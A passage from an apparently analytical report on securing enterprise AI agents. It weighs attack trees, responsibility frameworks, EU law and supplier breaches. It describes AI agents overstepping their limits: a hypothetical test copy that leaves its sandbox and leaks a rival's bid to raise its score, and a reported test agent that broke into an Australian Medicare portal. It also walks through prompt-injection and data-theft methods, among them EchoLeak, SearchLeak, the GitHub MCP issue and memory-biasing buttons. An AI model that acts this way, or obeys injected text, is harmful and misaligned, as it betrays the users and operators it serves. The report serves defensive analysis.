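A company can't stop the first step without refusing outside mail, and stopping the third depends on the model, which sometimes fails. The last step has three known versions and probably others. The second step is therefore the best place to block the attack, and ordinary software can do this because the mail system can identify messages from outside. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.

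Ravia also treats this step as the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to data that the text's sender has no right to see. Blocking the step would have made Copilot less useful, since employees often want answers that draw on both a customer's email and an internal document. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict the use of outside communications in some contexts. Before the fix, only Microsoft could block the step. Ravia says Aim Labs knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

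Reddy and Gujral state that the rule keeping outside content away from internal questions defeats the attack. Their table of which defences should stop which steps appears to contradict this, because it marks the rule as failing against the final, automatic leak. The statement and the table can both be right if the table covers each step in isolation. The rule does nothing once the data is already in the answer, but with the rule in place the attack never gets that far. A team that scores safeguards one step at a time can therefore undervalue the one that stops the whole attack. The table's marks are also predictions, because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests".

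A team drawing the tree in late 2024 could have written down the goal and the second step from public information, but it would have been much less likely to think of the Teams service. In August 2024, five months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, Rehberger had published another attack on Copilot, in which a malicious email led it to leak login codes. Willison, commenting on EchoLeak in June 2025, said he had already seen this kind of data theft in a dozen products.

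### Leaks after EchoLeak

Several later attacks used the same combination of outside text, private data and a way to send data out. In ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, a crafted email led ChatGPT's research agent to search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the company's device monitoring might show nothing, and a limit on outgoing traffic from the company's network would not have applied. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

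Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* describes GeminiJack, an attack that the security company Noma disclosed in December 2025. The attack hid instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. An employee's ordinary search in Google's Gemini Enterprise then set off the theft, again through an image address, even if the employee had never opened the poisoned item.

In June 2026 Microsoft fixed another leak in Copilot, which Varonis had discovered and named SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and files. The link carried the attacker's instructions into Copilot as if the user had typed them. A timing fault in how the page displayed answers, together with a gap in the list of permitted servers, then let the data out. According to TechRadar, the data left through Bing, which was on the list and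 would fetch an outside address.

Keeping outside emails away from internal documents would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions arrived in a link. An attack tree that covers both SearchLeak and EchoLeak therefore needs a second entry point, and it must describe their shared step more broadly, as text that the user did not write controlling a model that can reach the user's data. Both attacks also sent data out through a permitted server that passed the request to one that was not permitted. After EchoLeak, a team could have checked every permitted server for that ability instead of fixing only the one the researchers had used. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft did this and missed Bing.

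Other safeguards failed for simpler reasons. In 2025 researchers found that Salesforce's Agentforce enforced its list of trusted web domains, but the list was out of date and included a domain whose registration had expired. They could buy the domain for $5 and receive customer records there. In January 2026 researchers showed that Notion's assistant saved its edits before the user approved them, so an injected instruction could leak personnel data while the approval request was still on the screen. To find this flaw, a reviewer had to check whether approval came before the action, because a diagram showing only that human approval existed would have missed it.

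### Attacks in the wild

Beyond demonstrations of possible attacks, a few studies have measured what people try in practice. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. There were many false alarms because research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them.

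The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, harmless guidance for AI systems and some malicious attacks. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Two readings three months apart can't establish a trend, and readers can't tell from the percentage how many pages were involved.

Most of the attacks were crude. Some pages contained instructions meant to damage the computer of anyone whose assistant followed them. Google's researchers saw few advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. In a passage quoted by *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), they suggest that attackers have not yet used this research on a large scale.

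That conclusion applies only to attacks the method can find. A search for known patterns would probably miss text like the EchoLeak email, which was written to look like an ordinary request. The study also left out social media, which Google is covering separately, and could not include private email. Someone attacking the purchasing assistant would send a bid to one company and have no reason to publish it. A low count of advanced attacks on public pages is therefore mildly reassuring about assistants that browse the web, but it is weak evidence about the risk to assistants that read suppliers' mail.

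In early 2026, Microsoft's security researchers found companies attacking AI assistants for commercial gain. Some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt was meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Intrinsec reports that Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were attempts, and the count doesn't show how many assistants stored the preference.

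Like a supplier whose hidden text praises its own bid, these companies wanted the assistant to favour them. If a buyer at the manufacturer clicked such a button on a supplier's website, the purchasing assistant might favour that supplier in every later comparison. Requiring the buyer to confirm each new entry in the assistant's memory might help, if the buyer reads it, but keeping the bids apart or checking outgoing mail would not. The case suggests that some ordinary businesses will try injection when it looks like marketing.

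Intrinsec's atlas, published in July 2026, collects 36 cases of its own, and classes 20 as real incidents and 16 as research. Only two of the 20 incidents involved indirect prompt injection. Four came through the software supply chain, three involved misuse of an agent's tools, and three involved stolen or excessive use of computing. Intrinsec infers that supply chains and tools are the most important current risks because it found the most public reports about them. This inference is weak because some attacks are easier to detect than others. Anyone can inspect a malicious software package, whereas an answer that leaks a bid may look normal, so reports of malicious packages are likely to be more complete.

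Intrinsec also notes that many of the losses companies have seen began with ordinary intrusions, such as phishing or a stolen login, and grew because an AI assistant had access to too much. The manufacturer's tree for the stolen bid should therefore include an attacker who logs in as a buyer and asks the assistant for every bid, a request that none of the defences against injection would detect.

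### Harm without an outside attacker

Every case so far involved someone who wanted the outcome, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted while pursuing its assigned task. Suppose the manufacturer tests a new version of its purchasing assistant by running many copies on real bids and scoring each on how many missing delivery dates it obtains. The copies are meant to write only to made-up suppliers, but one finds that the connector can still reach the real mail server. It writes to real suppliers and quotes a rival's terms to hurry them along.

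An attack tree built from hostile goals has no root for this leak, because no adversary wanted it. The team could treat the assistant as the adversary, but would then have to guess the assistant's goal. "Obtain missing delivery dates" sounds harmless, and few analysts would foresee that it could lead to a leaked bid.

A fault tree can start from the root event "a copy under test reaches a real supplier", with the ways out of the test environment as its branches. The safeguards on those branches are the same whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or an assistant looking for a better score, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the cause.

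Disconnecting the test connector from the real mail server would close this branch. A system prompt instruction to write only to made-up suppliers would be insufficient because it works only if the copies follow it.

Running more copies of a model raises the chance that at least one finds a way out. If each of 1,000 independent copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the copies share a memory or message channel, the method can then spread to the others. Isolation between copies is therefore a separate layer of defence, and a company that runs many connected copies should assess them as a group.

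### What each method would have shown

The table compares four of the published cases. The last column gives the method most likely to have revealed the deciding step beforehand.

| Case | Attacker's goal | Layers present | Step that decided the outcome | Method most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Steal a company's internal data | Classifier, model training, link removal, server list, source references | Outside email and private data shared one model input | Attack tree |
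| Agentforce, 2025 | Steal customer records | List of trusted domains | A trusted domain had expired and was for sale | Review of each safeguard and what it relies on |
| Notion, 2026 | Steal personnel data | User approval | The edit took effect before approval | Attack tree with ordered steps, or a test of the whole stack |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | Bias later recommendations | Not reported | The assistant could save a preference from a link | Attack tree, if someone lists biased advice as a goal |

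Judging a method by attacks that are already public makes it easy to overrate, because anyone can draw an attack tree that contains a known attack. A fairer test is whether a team would have written down the decisive step with the information it had at the time. EchoLeak passes this test because a similar attack on the same product was already public. The expired-domain attack is more doubtful, because an analyst could have written "attacker controls a trusted domain" and then dismissed it as too unlikely to pursue.

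The published cases also give a distorted picture of layered defence. Companies rarely announce an attack that their second safeguard stopped, so in nearly every case on record, all the layers failed. The successes of attacker-goal models also go unrecorded, because a company that kept outside mail away from internal documents in 2024 has no incident to report. Those who publish have their own interests too. Aim Security's account of EchoLeak, for example, ends by recommending the company's own guardrails against this kind of attack.

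The manufacturer can collect better evidence about its own system by logging which layer stopped each attempt, including attempts that a later layer would have caught anyway. When a new attack on a similar assistant appears in the news, the team can also check, before changing its existing tree, whether the deciding step was already there, and record the result.

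## How responsibility is divided on paper, and what companies report

The manufacturer can log what its own safeguards do, but the provider runs the model and a vendor runs the guard classifier. If a supplier's email gets past both, somebody has to work out which company should fix what, and whether the others must be told. Cloud companies, industry groups and standards bodies have published ways to divide these duties. They broadly agree that a company is responsible for its own data, but disagree about who is responsible for prompt injection.

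### Five published divisions

Several of the divisions are based on cloud computing, where the split of responsibility depends on how much the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a company rents computers and runs the model itself. With platform as a service (PaaS), it builds an application, as the manufacturer does, on a model that someone else hosts. With software as a service (SaaS), it buys a finished application.

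Microsoft combines these arrangements with three layers. The AI platform runs the model and filters what goes in and out, the application connects the model to data and tools, and usage covers what staff do with the result. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products, which leave them the least to secure. Even then, according to a Microsoft e-book, the customer manages how staff use the product and secures the data they enter or generate.

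Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups AI systems by ownership into the five scopes of its *AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Pluralsight's *How to create a flywheel for generative AI security operations* lists these as a public consumer application, a business application with AI features, an application built on another firm's model, a model fine-tuned on the company's data, and a model the company trained itself. The manufacturer is in the third scope. Ryland (2024), in slides for AWS, describes the model in that scope as "versioned". Versioning helps only if customers get the version they request, and in Yang's experiment the version requested was sometimes not the one supplied.

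In the first two scopes, AWS marks only the customer's data as under the customer's control. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* adds four scopes for agents, based on how much they can do and how closely people oversee them. A company can use these scopes to see how much it controls, but it still has to decide who acts when something goes wrong.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assigns individual safeguards, or controls, to roles. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider (which supplies a platform for connecting and governing models), application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. The July 2026 version has 247 controls (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that some controls belong to the model provider, some to the customer, and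 others to several parties jointly.

Another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* in May 2026. The framework names eight kinds of party across five layers, and its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

The fifth division comes from a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It assigns duties to the developers who create or adapt a model or system, the system operators who deploy it, and the data custodians who control permissions on the data. It also covers end-users and other affected parties. Wired-Gov reports that the standard builds on the British government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, and that the government planned to update the code to match.

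| Division | What it sorts | Where the manufacturer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tasks, in three layers | It builds the application and governs its use |
| AWS | Uses of AI, in five scopes | Scope 3, its own application on another firm's model |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Controls, among five roles | Application provider and AI customer |
| CoSAI | Components, among eight kinds of party | Application developer, system governance and, through its buyers, user |
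| ETSI | Duties, among five groups | System operator, data custodian and, for the assistant itself, developer |

The two tooling vendors are harder to match to a role. The connector vendor roughly matches the Cloud Security Alliance's "orchestrated service provider" and CoSAI's "agentic platform provider", but neither list has an obvious role for a company that sells only a guard classifier.

### Responsibility for prompt injection

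In a set of 2026 slides, Microsoft places prompt injection and insecure MCP servers in the layer for agents and applications. MCP servers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The layer for platforms and models has the risks of poisoned training data and stolen models. A PaaS customer does much of the work in the application layer, so by Microsoft's general principle much of the responsibility for injection would fall to the manufacturer.

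CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. Bregkou lists prompt injection among the threats that the alliance's model security controls address, but also mentions a separate injection control among the application controls.

Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, puts almost all the responsibility on the company that runs the agent. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS write that "The model is never the control", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They want ordinary software to limit each search to what the user may see, before anything reaches the model. They also want every tool call to fail unless a rule allows it, and every high-impact action to go to a person, however confident the system is. By contrast,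 2023 joint guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart CISA recommend that providers of AI components take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users often can't see or understand the risks.

The manufacturer should plan as if prompt injection were its own responsibility, because only it can keep two suppliers' bids apart. When it negotiates with the provider, it should treat that responsibility as shared, because the provider can change the rate of missed injections without warning.

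Some security executives also think that customers have too much to build. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager 1Password, told Help Net Security that platforms should include sandboxed tools, short-lived credentials, policy checks and full logs as standard, with no custom engineering. Microsoft's documentation for its agent-building toolkit makes the application developer responsible for secure data flows, according to the summary in *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development* (Liberty, 2026). The disagreement matters most for a company like the manufacturer, which may have a few developers and no specialist in AI security.

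### CoSAI's single accountable party

CoSAI works through an attack in which an injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable, each for a different control:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility.
- The platform provider answers for isolating customers' systems from one another, so that the damage stays contained.
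- The application developer answers for input checks, guardrails and limits on data access.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot can reach, and having an incident procedure.

This is a sensible alternative to arguing about who was at fault for the incident, because each party has something specific to check. In the purchasing assistant's case, the last two parties are the same company.

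The rule of one accountable party is harder to apply to indirect injection. CoSAI's table lists who is accountable for each kind of text that enters the model. The customer is accountable for what users type and, under PaaS, for the system prompt, but accountability for retrieved documents under PaaS is "Shared". The manufacturer uses PaaS, and the supplier's stored bid is a retrieved document, so no single party is accountable for the text that carries the attack. CoSAI's summary of the cloud arrangements has a similar flaw. For IaaS, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although it defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer.

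CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the application developer accountable for application safety systems, and the guard classifier could fall under either entry. If it counts as content filtering, the provider would be accountable for a classifier that it did not build and may not know about, so the manufacturer would do better to assume that it counts as an application safety system.

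Accountability also shifts with the agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from L0 (information only) to L5 (full autonomy). The application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour at L2, where a person approves each plan, and at L3, where a person watches while the agent works within guardrails. At L4, where people handle only the exceptions, the agent platform's provider shares that accountability. So if the manufacturer stopped requiring buyers to approve routine emails, part of the accountability would pass, on paper, to a vendor that might not know about the change. CoSAI recommends reviewing the grade of any agent at L3 or above every quarter. It suggests contract clauses about accountability only at L5, though vendors would probably want to discuss them at L4.

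CoSAI sets no penalties. It leaves liability and remedies to regulation and contracts, and advises companies to cover both in their agreements with each vendor.

### What ETSI requires and what it recommends

ETSI distinguishes requirements, which use "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". The provisions that matter most to the purchasing assistant are as follows.

| Matter | Provision | Force |
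|---|---|---|
| Threats that a developer can't resolve | The developer tells the system operator, who tells end-users | Requirement |
| Security updates | The developer notifies the system operator | Requirement |
| Vulnerability reports | Developers and system operators publish a disclosure policy | Requirement |
| Logs of system and user actions | The system operator keeps them | Requirement |
| Evaluations of a released model | Whoever intends to use the model runs them again | Requirement |
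| Results of the developer's own tests | The developer shares them with the system operator | Recommendation |
| Changes to the model | The developer helps the operator evaluate them, for instance with early access | Recommendation |

The last two rows cover much of what the manufacturer needs from other companies. Without test results or early access to a new version, it has to rediscover weaknesses that its suppliers may already know about. Still, a developer that found a class of injected emails it could not stop would have to disclose this. For a company that rents the developer's model, this is the most useful duty in the standard.

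The definitions make it unclear who has that duty. A developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so the provider, both vendors and the manufacturer are all developers. When a threat arises from the combination of the connector and the model, each supplier can reasonably say that its own part works as designed. The manufacturer is then the developer that can't resolve the threat. The standard requires it to inform the system operator, but the manufacturer is also the system operator.

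ETSI also recommends that developers and system operators help affected parties to contain an incident. A rival whose bid leaks seems to belong in that group, although ETSI oddly defines it as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. ETSI recommends setting out the arrangements for this help in a contract, but only for end-users.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European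 Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

Anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of that system's provider. The provider must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers the information and technical access the provider needs. Such an agreement is close to what the manufacturer would want from its two vendors.

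The EU AI Act will require companies that deploy high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

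Buying machine parts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules. If the manufacturer adapted the assistant to rank job applicants, the manufacturer would become the provider of a high-risk system and have far heavier duties. The Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a leaked bid mainly harms a business. Even for a high-risk system, a leaked price would rarely count as a serious incident, a term that covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights.

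EU data protection law requires companies to notify the authorities of most personal data breaches within 72 hours, but a gearbox price is not personal data. The strongest duty to tell the rival supplier may therefore come from a confidentiality clause in the tender documents.

Official guidance is more detailed about risk management than about agents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what a company's governance should achieve, and CoSAI presents its own work as the missing account of who is responsible for what. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports that neither the NIST framework nor ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers controls such as checking the arguments of a tool call or logging injection attempts. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general security controls to AI, with separate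 versions for single agents and groups of agents. The NCSC post described in the first section is more direct than either framework, because it advises companies to design their systems on the assumption that the model will remain confusable.

Bregkou compared the alliance's 247 controls with several of these documents.

| Compared with | Fully matched | Partly matched | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
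| ISO 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The comparison comes from the alliance itself, and the counts show how many of its 247 controls the other documents contain. They do not show how many of the Act's duties those controls would fulfil, so a company that adopted all 247 could still break the law. A gap may also be deliberate. AIUC-1 lacks 104 of the controls, but 97 of those concern matters such as building security and staffing, which it leaves to other standards. The other seven include a control against prompt injection, a surprising omission from a certification for agents if Bregkou's reading is right.

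### Contracts and bug bounties

The frameworks leave remedies to contracts, and standard contracts offer few for a leaked bid. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 protected customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but they disclaimed implied warranties and capped most liability at about a year's fees. Losing a tender could cost the manufacturer, or the rival whose prices leaked, much more than the manufacturer pays for the model.

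Microsoft's terms for building agents similarly make customers responsible for complying with the laws and safety standards that apply to the agents they create. When an agent uses an outside tool, such as a web search, Microsoft applies separate data-processing terms. One request to the purchasing assistant can therefore fall under several agreements, each covering part of the process from the supplier's email to the reply.

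Notice of changes is another weak point. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. This gives customers time to test a replacement, but it doesn't cover cases where a different model answers a request without the customer noticing. The manufacturer could ask for clauses requiring the provider to identify the exact model behind every response and the guard vendor to announce when it retrains its classifier.

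Contracts can also restrict testing. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited bypassing a model's guardrails to obtain harmful output, including by prompt injection, without Anthropic's permission. A manufacturer that sends its own assistant test emails asking for a rival's bid probably isn't doing anything the policy was meant to prevent. It should still get written permission from the provider and both vendors, because testing the whole system means attacking all their products.

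Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, but only certain kinds. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded problems with what a model writes, such as jailbreaks, unless the researcher could show a further security effect on a covered service. Google's 2025 programme for AI products also excluded jailbreaks, but it offered to pay for reports of injected instructions that sent a victim's private data to an attacker. Google's rule is better for agents because it depends on the harm an attack causes.

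Neither approach suits a flaw that appears only with a particular combination of connector, classifier and permissions. Someone who found such a flaw in the purchasing assistant could report it to the manufacturer, if the manufacturer had the disclosure policy that ETSI requires. A supplier that tried to reproduce the flaw using only its own product would probably fail and close the report.

CoSAI suggests what evidence customers should demand from vendors. A model provider should supply documentation of its model, the results of attacks by its own testers, and a list of software components. An agent platform should document how its agents behave and how people can override them, and provide an independent audit of its security controls. None of this evidence covers how the products perform together, so the manufacturer still has to run the whole-stack tests described earlier.

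### The purchasing assistant's duties

The table below applies these documents to the assistant's seven layers. The second and third columns follow from how the example works. The last column gives any duty to report a failure that the documents assign, or "not assigned" if there is none.

| Layer | Who can configure it | Who can see it fail | Who must report the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document permissions | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, in its access logs | Not assigned |
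| Guard classifier | Guard vendor | Nobody at the time, and the manufacturer if a leak comes to light | Guard vendor, for threats it can't resolve (ETSI); not assigned for a single missed email |
| The model's training | Model provider | Provider sees the text, manufacturer sees the resulting tool call | Provider, for threats it can't resolve (ETSI) and for model vulnerabilities (CoSAI); not assigned for a single obeyed email |
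| Action gate | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Not assigned |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Manufacturer on its own network, connector vendor on its servers | Whichever of them runs the connection | Not assigned |
| Human approval | Manufacturer | The buyer, or whoever later reads the sent message | The buyer, on noticing something wrong (CoSAI) |
| Monitoring | Each company, for its own logs | Not assigned | Not assigned |

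Some of the empty cells are harmless. The manufacturer writes the rules for the action gate and reads its logs, so it doesn't need a reporting standard to learn of a failure there. Empty cells matter when one company sees the failure and another has to fix it.

Suppose a hidden instruction gets past the guard classifier and the model obeys it, but the action gate blocks the email the model tries to send. The manufacturer now has a working example of an attack that worked against two other companies' products. ETSI requires those companies to publish a policy for receiving such reports, but does not require the manufacturer to send one. If the manufacturer sends one anyway and the guard vendor fixes the fault, the vendor must notify its customers of the security update, but it does not have to send them the email that carried the instruction so that they can search their own archives for it.

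Monitoring is the row where responsibility is least settled. ETSI requires the system operator to keep logs, but the provider's records of each model call and the vendor's records of each classification belong to those companies, and nobody has to combine them. After a leak, the manufacturer could see which message went out, but it might not be able to see whether the classifier had given a borderline score to the email that caused the leak, unless its contract gave it access to the vendor's scores.

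### What companies report

Surveys suggest that many companies are not ready to secure even the parts they control. Cisco, which sells network and security products, reported in its *State of AI Security 2026* that 29% of organisations were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* repeats the figure without giving the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The respondents judged their own readiness, so the figure measures their confidence. A company that has never looked for emails containing injected instructions may feel better prepared than one that finds them every week.

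The AIUC-1 Consortium, the group behind the certification of that name, published a briefing with input from more than 40 security executives and a Stanford research group. According to Help Net Security, the consortium reported that only 21% of executives had complete visibility of their agents' permissions, tool use or data access, and that 80% of organisations had seen risky behaviour from agents. These figures also come without a sample size.

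The briefing's figures do not appear to describe one group of companies. It also reported that 86% of organisations had no visibility into their AI data flows, leaving 14% with any, but that 21% had complete visibility of what their agents could do or reach. Both can be true if the questions or the respondents differed, and the briefing does draw on other surveys. For example, it credits the consultancy EY with the finding that 64% of companies with a turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. Combining the percentages would therefore not give a reliable picture of the average company.

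Reports also describe the same figure differently. The account of the AIUC-1 briefing gives $670,000 as the extra cost of a breach that involves shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval). The account of the AWS and SANS guidance credits the figure to IBM's 2025 research, but describes it as the extra cost per breach at organisations with a lot of ungoverned shadow AI. This second version compares organisations rather than breaches, so the difference could have other causes, such as generally weaker security at companies with a lot of shadow AI.

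The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with the consultancy Accenture, reported that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This is more encouraging than Cisco's figure, but the two are compatible because a company can have an assessment process and still conclude that it isn't ready. The AWS and SANS guidance cites less encouraging figures from the consultancy McKinsey, which put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%. Much of the gap between 10% and 64% probably comes from differences in what counts as governance.

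A duty may go unassigned because a company assumes its supplier will handle it. For a paper published in 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Staff at 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems, and some expected the firms that supplied their machine-learning services to handle the problem. The supplier's terms now contradict that expectation, though the interviews predate company agents built on language models.

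The documents propose how to divide duties, and the surveys record what companies say they do, but neither can show whether a company that adopts one of these divisions has fewer breaches. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford group, told Help Net Security that the field is "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". He still expects specific technical controls to work better than general governance, and compares them to multi-factor login, which he says reduced breaches in a way that policy commitments could not.

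The analogy is reasonable, since it takes a rule about attachments, not a committee, to stop an email. Koyejo also says that early adopters of such standards report faster procurement and easier audits. These commercial benefits may explain much of the interest in certification. He co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study of these controls at a financial firm, so he has a stake in the matter.

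Even a large comparison of incident rates could mislead, because a company that logs every tool call will find leaks that another would miss, and its record will look worse. Researchers could avoid this by sending the same test attacks to companies that use different frameworks and counting how many succeed, but they would need permission from each company and all its suppliers.

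## Failures at the boundaries between companies

A company can do its own part well and still lose data because of something its supplier did or failed to mention. Reports on four cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show, at least roughly, who controlled the decisive step, who could have seen it, and when anyone told the party at risk.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

Many companies' websites use Drift, an AI chatbot from the American sales software maker Salesloft. Drift connects to a customer's other software with OAuth tokens, stored credentials that let one program into another without a password. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep their customer records. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected.

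The attackers did not have to fool the chatbot. Salesloft held the tokens, so it controlled the decisive step. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. Customers might have noticed unusual requests in their own Salesforce accounts, but those requests carried a valid credential from an application they had approved.

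Salesloft published a notice on 20 August, two days after the last of these thefts, saying that it had detected a security issue and urging customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens. Customers learned that from Google on 26 August, so for six days those who had read the notice knew to reconnect Drift but not to check what data had already been taken. The notice also covered only the Salesforce connection, although the campaign spread to other Drift integrations, according to an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council.

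In the suppliers' defence, Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, which had accepted valid tokens as designed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* also reports that Salesloft itself revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, without waiting for customers to act. That stopped further theft by this route, but customers also needed to know what had happened.

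### The GitHub connector

GitHub's official connector lets an assistant work with a developer's public and private repositories, the folders that hold software projects. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, showed that a stranger could use the connector to reach the private ones. The stranger writes instructions in an issue, which is a public comment about a problem, and files it in one of the developer's public repositories. When the developer's assistant reads the issue, it follows the instructions, opens private repositories and leaks what it finds.

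The text of the issue, quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, was almost friendly. It contained praise for the project, regret that its author was not better known, and a proposal to fix this by reading the README of every repository the author had.

The demonstration used Anthropic's desktop application with GitHub's connector. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the connector had the same rights as the user's account. GitHub controlled the connector, Anthropic controlled the model, and the developer controlled access and the approval of each action. GitHub's permission checks worked correctly, because the developer was allowed to open the private repositories.

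Invariant published the attack on GitHub's MCP connector on 26 May 2025. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Invariant's researchers describe the problem as one of architecture, not a flaw in the connector's code. With no bug to patch, users have to protect themselves by approving actions one by one or giving the connector access to a single repository. Only the developer can catch the leak before it happens, by checking every action, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow" and so may not see the screen that would show it.

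### A weakness that the supplier calls intended

In 2026, security researchers and a supplier disagreed about whether there was a fault in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind GitHub's connector and many others. In a method called STDIO, an application runs a command from its settings to start an MCP connector on its own machine, then exchanges text with it. Tom's Hardware explains that the protocol's official development kits let text from a user enter that command unchecked. An outsider who can write to the settings can therefore run a command of their choice on the machine.

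OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms and that one design choice led to at least ten flaws rated high or critical. These are its firmest figures. The 200,000 servers in the title are an upper limit, and the findings list just over 7,000 as exposed. Downloads measure how popular the software is, not how many copies an attacker could reach. OX also sells a product that looks for these settings.

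Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change it. OX reports that the company called the behaviour intentional and a secure default, and said developers are responsible for cleaning the input. Another security firm, ARMO, took a similar view. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that starting a connector is no more dangerous than installing any other software package, so teams should vet connectors as they vet packages. Patch Day Alert replies that this doesn't settle whether a designer bears some responsibility when its default leads many products to repeat the same mistake.

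Both sides are partly right. STDIO is meant to run commands, and an application that lets strangers edit its settings has its own flaw. But a safer default in the official kits would protect everyone who builds on them. Without one, the developers of more than 200 projects must each get the same check right. It is also unclear to an outsider who owns the standard, because Anthropic refused the change even though it had donated MCP to a body within the Linux Foundation the previous December.

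For the manufacturer in the earlier sections, who checks the input to its connector matters more than who wins this argument. "The developer" could mean the connector vendor, which wrote the software, or the manufacturer, which configured it, and neither will check the input if each thinks the term means the other.

### The Medicare portal

The last case involved a party that wasn't using the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating a model internally by having an agent research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public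 and non-public files.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
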